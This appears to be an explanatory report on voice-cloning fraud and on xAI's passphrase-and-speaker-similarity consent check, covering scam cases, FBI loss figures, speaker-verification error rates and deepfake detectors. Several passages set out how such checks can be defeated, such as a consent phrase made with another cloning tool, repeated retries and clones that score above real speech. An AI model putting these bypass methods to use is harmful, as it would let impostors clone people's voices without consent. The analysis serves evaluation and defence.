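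Most of this evidence concerns strangers. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of trials, even with four names to choose from. A mother might notice something wrong with a clone of her son's voice that would fool anyone else, but she probably wouldn't be listening for it. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voices full attention, and that people might be easier to fool in real life.

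Practice may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech, but the listeners got no better at telling it from real speech.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. They found that listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of spontaneous speech from that of length. The cloned voices only repeated the words of real people's answers, so no one in the study talked to a clone. A live agent like xAI's has to make up its own answers, so a long call also gives the listener a chance to notice a strange one.

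## What harm have cloned voices done?

In several well-known cases, a cloned voice caused harm in a single recording or phone call, so the victim had little chance to notice a strange answer. People have used clones, or allegedly used them, to scam families, impersonate executives, make political calls and fake endorsements by performers. Journalists have also used them to get past banks' voice checks. Some of the people responsible have admitted what they did, but in other cases the only evidence of AI is that the victim recognised the voice.

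### Family emergencies

In a grandparent scam, a caller tells an older person that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once. In 2025 a court sentenced a man from the Bronx to four to eight years in prison for his role in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire described the case in a letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). One victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". The letter gives the sentencing date as June, but the newspaper article it cites appeared on 24 September.

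The sentence doesn't establish that anyone cloned a voice. The Washington Times (2025) reported the clones as fact, but in Hassan's letter the claim comes from the victims. They may well be right, but listeners in experiments often mistook a clone for the real person, and a frightened parent might also mistake a sobbing stranger for their son.

The scam also works without a clone. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2022) describes a call in October 2020 that cost an elderly victim in Nashua $18,000, nearly as much as the three families lost together. The caller said the victim's grandchild was under arrest after a car accident, and the department mentions no imitation of the grandchild's voice. A clone probably makes such a call more convincing, but these cases can't show by how much.

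### Executives and their lawyers

Companies have lost far more. Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million ($108 million) in 2026, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to arrange transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Authorities helped recover about €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing.

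The message and the call seemed to come from two different people, so each made the other more believable. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the FBI describes the same method in other business frauds, where criminals email instructions to send money, then call using a cloned voice to confirm the instructions.

Scammers have used cloned voices since at least 2019. Hassan's letter mentions a manager at a British energy company who wired more than $240,000 that year after a scammer used a clone of his boss's voice to order the payment. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers for a scammer using a clone of a client's voice.

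American prosecutors allege an even larger scheme. In November 2026 they unsealed charges against three men accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers on calls and taking about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's release refers to imitation of "voices or images", so it is unclear how much of the money depended on cloned voices. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations in court.

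### Banks' voice identification

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice, with software that compares the caller to a stored sample. Hassan warns in her letter that clones can get past these systems. She cites a 2023 Vice article in which a reporter described breaking into a bank account with an AI-generated voice, and a 2024 BBC report that a customer's cloned voice had beaten banks' security checks.

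Both were tests, and the letter gives no example of a criminal emptying an account this way. In the Hong Kong case, the clone deceived a human manager. The tests are still relevant to xAI because its speaker similarity check relies on the same kind of comparison.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in a voice like President Joe Biden's. The call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Prosecutors alleged that it also suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

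Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted that he had arranged the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, though the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. A street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording. Kramer also disguised the number so that the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat.

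Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), he told the jury he had meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI. On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Kramer had admitted to the cloning, so the acquittal doesn't cast doubt on it. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, the company that delivered the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

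### Performers

Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026) describes how David Anthony Sanchez, a 36-year-old from Florida, posed as the popular online streamer N3ON to the organisers of a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke). He set up accounts in N3ON's name, played both the streamer and his representative, and signed agreements. He then sent a recording that used a clone of N3ON's voice to confirm that the streamer would take part. The organisers paid him about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and in November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison.

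In this case, the organisers lost the money and N3ON had no control over what his voice endorsed. Performers can also lose control over how their voices are used when no fraud is involved, and some have sued AI companies for using their recordings as training data.

### What the FBI's $893 million counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, linked $893 million of losses to AI in 2025. It was the first year in which the center tracked AI separately. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives the breakdown:

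| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money) | $30.3 million |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million |
| Personal data breaches | $18.8 million |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million |
| Distress scams, with a relative's cloned voice | More than $5 million |
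| All complaints that mention AI | $893.3 million |

The list leaves out some smaller categories, and another row may also include the distress scams. The total comes from 22,364 complaints and is about 4% of all losses reported to the center.

The FBI counted a complaint only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. The $893 million includes losses to scams that used fake celebrity videos or love letters written by chatbots, as well as cloned voices. It leaves out victims who never suspected AI, so SecureWorld considers it a minimum. SecureWorld also notes that complaints mentioning AI accounted for less than 8% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud.

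But the method could also overcount. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told a Senate committee in July that some investment scams lure people with software that supposedly uses AI to trade cryptocurrency (Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*). A victim who mentioned the supposed AI in a complaint could have added to the AI total, even if the software never existed.

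The $5 million for distress scams, about 0.6% of the total, is the only figure in the table specific to voice cloning. Like the New Hampshire case, the FBI's figure depends on people's own belief that they heard a synthetic voice. Some will have mistaken a human actor for AI, and others will have heard a clone without realising it. Many victims also never report a scam. Winters estimates that the true cost of online scams is seven to 25 times the reported amount. If that applied to distress scams, the losses would be roughly $35 million to $125 million, but the range is not very reliable because the reported figure is so small and doubtful.

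The figure also leaves out scams that use cloned voices of executives, which caused the largest known losses. The theft from Fideuram alone was more than three times the FBI's AI-linked total for business email compromise, though the two figures come from different countries and years. These figures don't provide a reliable total for voice cloning. Hassan's letter cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could enable up to $40 billion of fraud a year in the United States by 2027, but that forecast covers all generative AI.

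### When a scammer doesn't need a clone

A scammer who claims to be from the tax office needs a confident voice, but not a particular person's, because the victim has never heard the real official. The same is true of a fake bank employee or technician. A romance scammer can invent a person and use any attractive voice. Hassan notes in the letter that ElevenLabs offers "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", including one called "the sophisticated charmer".

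Consent checks don't stop these scams. xAI's passphrase check applies when someone clones a voice, so a scammer who uses a built-in voice such as Eve doesn't have to pass it. Winters reports 2025 losses of almost $798 million to government impersonation and $929 million to romance scams, though both figures include scams that didn't use AI.

The Biden robocall needed a particular voice, as did the attacks on banks' voice identification. The recording of N3ON probably did too, since people who want to hire a streamer are likely to know how he sounds. The scams on families may not need one, because a caller can play the police officer or the lawyer instead of the grandchild. In 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of calls in which the voice resembled a relative or an officer. At least two residents believed the callers, and one paid $5,000. Even at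 Fideuram, the clone mattered only if Molesini knew the lawyer's voice, and Reuters doesn't report whether he did.

A consent check therefore helps most when a fraudster imitates a voice the listener knows. To catch fraud that uses generic voices, a company has to monitor how its customers use them, for example by searching for scripts in which the speaker claims to be from a bank. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, a bill in Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would cover both imitations of real people and invented people presented as real.

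### The senators' letters

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to four companies that offer voice cloning on 16 April 2026, two weeks before Custom Voices came out. The letters went to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. They drew on a Consumer Reports test, which found that most of the cloning products it examined relied on customers' own word that they had permission to clone a voice.

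She asked each company how it verifies that speakers have consented to the cloning of their voices. She asked whether it required a recording made in real time, whether it required audio that wasn't already public, perhaps of a set length or from a unique script, and how it made sure that this audio was authentic. Without such checks, an impostor could submit a consent recording found online or made with another cloning tool. xAI's passphrase check is one possible way to meet the first two requirements.

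Hassan also asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the clone existed. She asked for the success rate of its "no-go voices" policy, which is supposed to block clones of certain public figures. Her other questions were about children's voices, scam phrases, watermarks and reports to the police.

In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, an ElevenLabs spokesperson responded that the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and both automated and human reviews. The statement, as Axios reports it, contains none of the numbers Hassan asked for. LOVO, Speechify and VEED did not immediately comment. Axios adds that nobody has accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

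xAI was not among the recipients, and it had no cloning product on sale at the time. But it had received an earlier letter about scams. On 11 December 2025, Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to xAI and other AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They posed 16 questions about measures against scams, personal data in training and cooperation with the police, and asked for answers by 14 January. According to The Washington Times, the senators cited the New Hampshire grandparent scam and its cloned voices. xAI opened its voice agent API to customers six days after that letter.

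### Whether Custom Voices was involved

None of these accounts mentions Custom Voices. Most of the events, including the theft from Fideuram, happened before 1 May 2026, so the product can't have been used in them. The alleged $129 million scheme might have overlapped with its first weeks, since prosecutors date the scheme to between 2024 and 2026 and police made the first arrest on 17 June. But Bot Mutiny notes that the Justice Department didn't name the tools used.

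xAI can take little credit for this absence. Custom Voices is only seven months old, and the Fideuram and N3ON cases took months or longer to become public. A victim also has no way to tell from a phone call which company's software produced the voice.

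## How does xAI check that the voice is yours?

xAI tries to prevent misuse before a clone exists, with a check in two stages. First, its speech-to-text software transcribes the passphrase and matches the words "in real time", according to xAI's launch post. Then xAI computes one speaker embedding from that short clip and another from the full reference recording, and compares the two.

According to xAI, the passphrase check confirms "intent and presence", meaning that someone is at the microphone and wants to make a voice. Anybody can read a sentence, so matching the words can't show whose voice it is. The speaker similarity check tests whether the person who read the passphrase is also the speaker in the recording. If Anna reads the phrase and then plays a minute of Ben's speech into the microphone, the words will match, but the embeddings should be too far apart, and xAI should refuse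 to create the voice.

Neither stage identifies Anna. xAI doesn't mention a stored sample of the customer's voice, like the ones banks use, or any comparison with an identity document or the name on the account. In a panel in the launch post, xAI tells speakers to read the passphrase "to confirm your identity", but the check can establish at most that one person made both clips. That may be enough for consent, since permission has to come from the speaker, whatever their name is.

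### Matching the words

Once the software has a transcript, it has to decide whether it matches the phrase closely enough. The phrase in xAI's post, "My voice is my key", has five words. If the software got 2.4% of words wrong, the rate xAI reports for video and podcasts, and the errors were independent, about one in nine correct readings would have a mistake in the transcript. The error rate should be lower for a short, known phrase, but requiring a perfect transcript would still reject some people who had read it correctly, so xAI may well allow small errors.

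The phrase is also rather weak evidence of intent, because it doesn't mention cloning. Someone who thought they were testing a microphone could read it without knowing that xAI was about to copy their voice. A sentence like "I agree that xAI may make a copy of my voice" would be harder to misunderstand.

### How a network learns to tell voices apart

xAI hasn't said which embedding software it uses, but most current systems work in much the same way. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, describe the usual design. The network computes features for each short slice of the clip, combines them across the whole clip (usually by taking averages and measures of spread), and converts the result into a fixed number of values. Their own network produces 192. A two-second clip and a two-minute recording both end up as lists of the same length, which makes it possible to compare them.

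To train the network, developers give it clips from thousands of people and have it work out which of them is speaking. Each person in the training data has a "centre", a direction in the space of embeddings, and the network should place that person's clips close to it. For a clip by speaker y, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −log(u ÷ (u + v))

u = exp(s × cos(θ_y + m))

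v = the sum of exp(s × cos θ_j) over every other speaker j

Here θ_y is the angle between the clip's embedding and the correct speaker's centre, and θ_j is the angle between the embedding and another speaker's centre. The loss falls as the embedding moves towards the correct centre and away from the others. The number s controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences in angle.

The margin m is meant to make the task harder. Suppose a clip lies 40° from the right speaker's centre and 50° from the nearest wrong one. The network has the right answer, but by only 10°. With a margin of 15°, the formula treats the 40° as 55°, so the clip counts as closer to the wrong speaker and the loss stays high. The network can reduce the loss only by packing each person's clips more tightly together, which leaves wider gaps between people.

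The network also has to learn to ignore sounds that don't come from the speaker's voice. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. They altered many of the clips by adding noise or echo, or by compressing them as telephone networks and MP3 encoders do. Because the speaker in each clip stayed the same, the network learned to rely less on the effects of the room and the connection.

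After training, developers can set aside the list of training speakers and keep the part of the model that produces embeddings. This part also produces useful embeddings for customers who were not in the training data, because features that distinguish 60,000 people mostly distinguish new people too.

### Comparing two clips

The software compares the embeddings with cosine similarity, the same measure developers use to score clones. It multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. It accepts the pair if the final score reaches a threshold the developer has chosen.

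Suppose the passphrase clip has the embedding (0.60, 0.80, 0.00), and the threshold is 0.75. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Reference recording | Embedding | Sum of products | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | (0.50, 0.80, 0.33) | 0.30 + 0.64 + 0.00 = 0.94 | 0.94 | Accept |
| Another speaker | (0.90, 0.10, 0.42) | 0.54 + 0.08 + 0.00 = 0.62 | 0.62 | Reject |

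All three embeddings have a length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) of almost exactly 1, so dividing by the lengths barely changes the result. The embedding of the same speaker's recording is about 20° from that of the passphrase clip, and the other speaker's is about 52° away.

The effect of a 0.75 threshold depends on the network that produces the scores. In Zyphra's test, real pairs of clips from one person averaged 73.8 out of 100, so with that software a threshold of 0.75 could have rejected around half of them. A developer has to choose the threshold by testing the network on many pairs of clips, ideally ones that resemble what customers will record.

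A high score isn't proof of identity either. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't support the popular idea that a voice is fixed and unique, like a fingerprint. One person's voice changes with mood, tiredness and age, and different people's voices overlap. In their view, good test results show only that software can separate speakers under the test's conditions.

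### Two kinds of mistake

A false acceptance happens when the software accepts clips from two different people. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, cite a case from 2017 in which a customer's twin got past the voice recognition of the bank HSBC. In a false rejection, the software turns down two clips from the same person. The two rates have different denominators:

false acceptance rate = accepted pairs from different people ÷ all pairs from different people

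false rejection rate = rejected pairs from the same person ÷ all pairs from the same person

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. These invented figures show the trade for 1,000 pairs of each kind:

| Threshold | Different people accepted | Same person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100 (10%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| 0.70 | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 0.75 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
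| 0.80 | 5 (0.5%) | 60 (6%) |
| 0.85 | 1 (0.1%) | 150 (15%) |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are the same, here 2%. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number. But a company can choose a different threshold, and probably should for a check against impostors.

Ahmed and Imtiaz measured how often a stricter threshold rejects genuine speakers. They tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used open system, on recordings of 40 people and found an equal error rate of 0.9%. When they allowed only one false acceptance per 1,000 pairs, it rejected 5.1% of genuine pairs. An older system, x-vector, had an equal error rate of 8.4% and rejected 54.7% of genuine pairs under the same limit.

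The choice also depends on how many impostors there are. Suppose 10,000 people try to make a voice, 100 of them are impostors, and both error rates are 2%. The software stops 98 impostors and lets two through, but it also rejects 198 honest customers, who make up about two thirds of everyone it rejects. Those customers will complain or go to a competitor, while a person whose voice an impostor has cloned may never find out. A company therefore has a commercial reason to set the threshold low, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI has done so.

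### How often current systems get it wrong

Speaker verification has become much more accurate on its standard test, VoxCeleb1, which uses YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 8.8% for an early statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1's original set of pairs. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that reached 0.14%.

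These figures don't apply in every setting. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 public systems on more than nine million pairs of clips covering eleven kinds of difficulty, such as distant microphones, overlapping voices and a change of language. Even the best system had an average error rate of 9.96%. The strongest systems had error rates of 20% to 22% on accents and dialects, and 26% to 27% when the two clips came from different genres of speech.

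xAI's check is easier than most of those tests. Customers record both clips in one sitting, normally with the same microphone in the same room. The main difficulty is the length of the passphrase clip, because "My voice is my key" takes only one or two seconds to say. Yin and colleagues measured equal error rates on VoxCeleb1 for clips of several lengths:

| System | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds | Full clip |
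|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 18.6% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| ReDimNet-B4 | 11.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| FineSpeaker | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

A short clip contains only a few vowels and consonants, so the network can't easily separate the speaker's voice from the sounds in the phrase. Lengthening the clip from one second to two cuts the error rate by more than half in all three systems. Shangguan and colleagues found the same pattern across their 18 systems. The average error on VoxCeleb clips fell from 31.2% at half a second to 4.7% at three seconds, but on a set of Chinese recordings it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%.

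Training can recover some of this loss. Borodin and colleagues limited every clip to four seconds, and their retrained network still had an equal error rate of 0.35%, compared with 1.60% for the public version they started from.

If xAI's software is about as good as the best of these systems and its phrase is that short, an equal error rate of very roughly 2% to 4% seems plausible. The actual rate could be lower, because the other clip lasts about a minute and the recording conditions match. But matching conditions could also help an impostor. Yang and colleagues point out that embeddings pick up recording conditions as well as the speaker, so two people who use the same microphone in the same room may get slightly more similar embeddings than they should. Similar voices are also harder to tell apart. ReDimNet-B4's error rate was 6.4% at one second and 3.0% at two on a version of VoxCeleb1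 in which every pair of different speakers shares a gender and nationality.

#### Noise

Borodin and colleagues made 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1 clips, with noise, echo, missing frequencies and various kinds of compression. The public network's equal error rate on this mixture was 7.21%, and retraining lowered it to 1.99%. Noise therefore causes far fewer errors when developers have trained the network to handle it. xAI's customers also have a reason to record somewhere quiet, because the clone would copy the noise.

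Other people talking may be a bigger problem. In recordings of meetings, Shangguan and colleagues found an average error rate of 4.8% with light overlap between speakers and 17.6% with heavy overlap. A customer who records in a busy office might therefore fail the check, though xAI tells customers to record only one voice.

#### Illness

*Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024) lists "cold-affected speech" among the difficulties for speaker recognition, but the measurements are mostly of more serious conditions and date from before 2025. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) used Dutch recordings of the same people before and after surgery for oral cancer. Verification got worse after the surgery, and it worsened more when the speech problem was more severe.

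The errors seem to be mainly false rejections. *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment* (2023) also compared oral cancer patients' speech before and after treatment. The embeddings changed with each patient's voice, so the software had more trouble recognising patients after treatment. The false acceptance rate, which measures how often the software mistakes one person for another, stayed almost the same at every threshold.

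*The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* seems to contradict this. It reports equal error rates of 2.4% to 3.1% for three groups of adults with speech disorders, against 3.1% for healthy adults. One group, with disorders of the voice itself, had a significantly lower error rate than the healthy adults. The likely explanation is that an unusual voice is easy to recognise as long as it stays the same, and that the problems in the cancer studies arose because the voices changed between recordings.

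If so, illness should hardly affect xAI's check. A customer with a cold has it in both clips, so they will probably pass and get a clone that sounds like someone with a cold.

#### Acting and age

A change in delivery is more likely to cause errors. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on acted emotional speech. The average equal error rate rose from 8.3% when both clips were neutral to 19.1% when both were fearful and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. Five of the systems were general speech models not trained to recognise speakers, so these averages are higher than they would be for purpose-built checks.

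xAI's documentation tells customers to speak expressively in the reference recording, but Yang and colleagues note that people who deliberately change their pitch or voice quality can confuse both listeners and software. If an actor reads the passphrase in her ordinary voice and then records a minute as a growling villain for a game, xAI might reject her, even though both clips are hers and she has consented. She could try reading the passphrase in character.

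Age matters too. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025), in *SVeritas*, report these equal error rates for the network ReDimNet:

| Age group | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|
| Teens | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| Twenties | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Thirties | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Fifties | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Seventy and over | 1.6% | 8.9% |

Some of these groups are small (only 17 speakers were women over seventy), so the exact figures are not very reliable. The rates also don't show whether a group would have more false rejections or more false acceptances under a shared threshold. But they suggest that a single overall error rate from xAI would hide large differences between customers.

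### What xAI hasn't published

In its launch post, xAI gives neither the threshold nor any error rates for either stage. Its documentation doesn't describe the check at all, and The Decoder's report on the launch adds no figures. Withholding the threshold is defensible, since publishing it might help an attacker. But Ahmed and Imtiaz explain that the international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, calls for developers to report both kinds of error at a stated operating point, along with the uncertainty and the test conditions. xAI could publish its false acceptance and false rejection rates in this form without revealing the threshold.

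The size of the test would also matter. Ahmed and Imtiaz point out that the lowest false acceptance rate a test can measure is roughly one divided by the number of pairs from different people. xAI would need at least a million such pairs to support a claim of one false acceptance in a million. Zero false acceptances in a trial with a few hundred employees would be very weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether the phrase changes each time. "My voice is my key" appears only in panels that illustrate the check, so it may be just an example. If every customer reads the same words, an impostor can prepare a clip in advance. With a random phrase, they would have to produce the right words on the spot. Length matters too, because errors fall quickly between one second of speech and two. A fifteen-word phrase would take perhaps five seconds to read and would give the software much more speech to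 analyze.

xAI hasn't explained what happens after a failed attempt. The documentation's table of errors has entries for overlong recordings and missing keys but none for a failed voice check. That table covers the API, so the console may well have its own messages and limits. Unlimited retries would weaken any threshold. With a 2% chance of a false acceptance each time, ten independent attempts would give an impostor about an 18% chance of getting through. Real attempts with the same two voices wouldn't be independent, because they would tend to get similar scores, but an impostor could vary their delivery until one worked.

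xAI says that "every custom voice" goes through both stages, but it hasn't explained how that works for Enterprise customers, whose upload requests include no passphrase clip. They may complete the check elsewhere, or xAI may rely on their contracts.

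## Can the check keep its promise that nobody else's voice can be cloned?

In its launch post, xAI promises that "You can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording" and that "you can't clone someone else's voice". The Decoder repeated both promises in its report on the launch, but only as xAI's claims.

The second promise, taken literally, conflicts with xAI's suggestions, since a company that clones its chief executive's voice is cloning someone else's voice. xAI presumably means that nobody can clone a voice unless its owner takes part. To guarantee that, the check would have to confirm that a living person is speaking into the microphone and that the reference recording is of the same person. The check's two stages test something slightly different from this.

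### What the two stages can show

A transcript of the passphrase shows which words reached the microphone. Speech-to-text works as well on a podcast as on a person in the room, so a correct transcript is not evidence of liveness, meaning that the speech comes from a person speaking now. xAI nevertheless says this stage confirms "presence".

A high score on the speaker similarity check means the two clips probably came from the same source, but that source might not be the account holder, or even a person.

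Together, the two stages should stop someone who has only an old interview with the victim from cloning their voice, apart from the occasional false acceptance, because the interview won't contain the passphrase. The check is much weaker against synthetic speech, which can have both the right words and the right voice.

Speaker matching isn't designed to notice that a voice is synthetic. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the threshold of their speaker verification software so high that it should accept only one human impostor in 10,000. It still accepted 43% to 83% of the cloned speech, depending on the cloning system.

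*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness. Its speaker verification system had an equal error rate of 5% against human impostors and much higher rates against cloned voices.

A stricter threshold may not help much. In Zyphra's tests, clones got higher similarity scores than real recordings of the same person, so a company that raised the threshold could reject genuine speakers before it rejected clones. xAI's customers make both clips in one sitting, which should raise their scores but doesn't lower a clone's.

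### The Consumer Reports study

The best evidence on how consent checks fail comes from a study of xAI's competitors. In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports assessed six voice cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to IT Brew, the investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio.

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required customers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio with all four products, according to a study quoted in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

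Resemble AI wanted audio recorded in real time for a customer's first clone. The investigators got past this by playing a recording of the employee, though IT Brew says the clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. Playing speech through a loudspeaker adds flaws, which the cloning model copies.

Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought this easy to bypass with a statement generated by another cloning tool, but doesn't say whether the investigators did so. NBC Miami, however, calls the safeguard "somewhat effective" and counts only the other five products as easy to bypass. In both accounts, the requirement stops people who have no other cloning tool.

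xAI combines a live recording, like Resemble AI's, with a spoken phrase, like Descript's, and then compares the speakers. That should close the gap the investigators found at Resemble AI, because an ordinary old recording doesn't contain the phrase. It doesn't close the gap at Descript. In Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the organisation called on companies to add a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent. xAI has one, which puts it ahead of where four of the six companies stood in early 2025.

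### Hugging Face's consent gate

Seven months later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a demonstration of a similar check, *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. One states consent and names the cloning model, and the other covers a variety of vowels and consonants. An example of the consent sentence begins "I give my consent to use my voice for generating audio". Once speech recognition software confirms that the speaker has read both sentences, the cloning model uses that recording as its reference.

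This design has two advantages over what xAI describes. The consent sentence makes clear what the speaker is agreeing to, which xAI's example phrase doesn't. And because the consent clip is also the reference recording, there is no second clip that could come from somebody else. But the model has to learn the voice from only about 20 words of consent plus the other sentence, while xAI wants 90 seconds or more.

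The post recommends recording directly from a microphone, with no option to upload a file, but warns that the design is "not foolproof" because someone could generate the phrase with another text-to-speech system. It mentions three possible improvements: checks on where the audio came from, data from the moment of recording and a comparison of speaker embeddings. xAI already compares speaker embeddings, but this can't rule out a synthetic phrase in the right voice.

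This kind of check also can't detect whether a speaker has been misled. Someone who reads xAI's phrase aloud as a favour to a friend would probably pass, because they are live, human and the same person in both clips. In the comments under the post, one developer describes "suspicious requests" from near strangers for recordings of his voice.

### Detecting synthetic speech

The standard remedy is to add a detector that judges whether the speech came from a person, regardless of who. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, all current detectors extract features from the audio, and a classifier uses them to decide whether the speech is real or fake. The features may come from formulas that experts designed for ordinary speech, or from a large neural network trained on real recordings. Many of the best systems combine several kinds of features.

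These detectors mostly pick up small flaws in the waveform that listeners wouldn't notice, rather than odd phrasing or emotion. But in two earlier test collections, a detector could score well partly by measuring silence, because real clips tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. Wang and colleagues removed these silences for ASVspoof 5, the fifth in a series of public detection challenges.

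Contributors also made the fakes harder to catch by tuning their cloning systems against trial detectors before making the final clips. None of the 16 kinds of attack in the evaluation set appeared in the training data. The evaluation set for detectors has 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fake ones, many of them compressed as they would be on a phone call or a website.

In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report results on this set for their own company's detector and several others. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) adds results for a recent research system. A detector's equal error rate is based on two kinds of error, missing fakes and flagging real speech as fake.

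| Detector | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| AASIST, the organisers' baseline (2024) | 29.12% |
| Best challenge entry (2024) | 2.59% |
| *Unified Shared Encoder* (2026) | 3.60% |
| Hiya (commercial) | 0.79% |
| Resemble AI (commercial) | 0.45% |
| ARCAS 290M (commercial) | 0.14% |

ARCAS made 521 mistakes on 680,774 clips. Similar accuracy on xAI's passphrase clips would close most of the gap that synthetic speech leaves in the check. Resemble AI's place in the table shows that a company can sell both voice cloning and a good detector.

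There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The attacks were new to the teams that entered the 2024 challenge, but the collection has been public since. King warns that public test data can end up in the training data of large models, which makes it hard to find test clips that a detector hasn't been trained on. The research system's error rate also varied widely around its average, from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on the hardest.

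#### Unfamiliar generators

King calls detecting speech from unfamiliar generators the hardest problem in the field. A detector trained on the flaws of older cloning models may miss speech made by newer ones.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect on a detector trained on Mandarin speech from three cloning systems. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on speech from those systems and 24.84% on a second set, with speech from eight newer systems. The second set had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a rise this large is unlikely to be chance. Changing the language raised the error rate much less, to 3.48% and 4.59% on two English collections.

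The same pattern appears across the field. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) presents a public leaderboard covering 14 collections and notes that many models do well on particular collections but struggle with unseen data. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) finds limited evidence on how to build a general detector for varied conditions.

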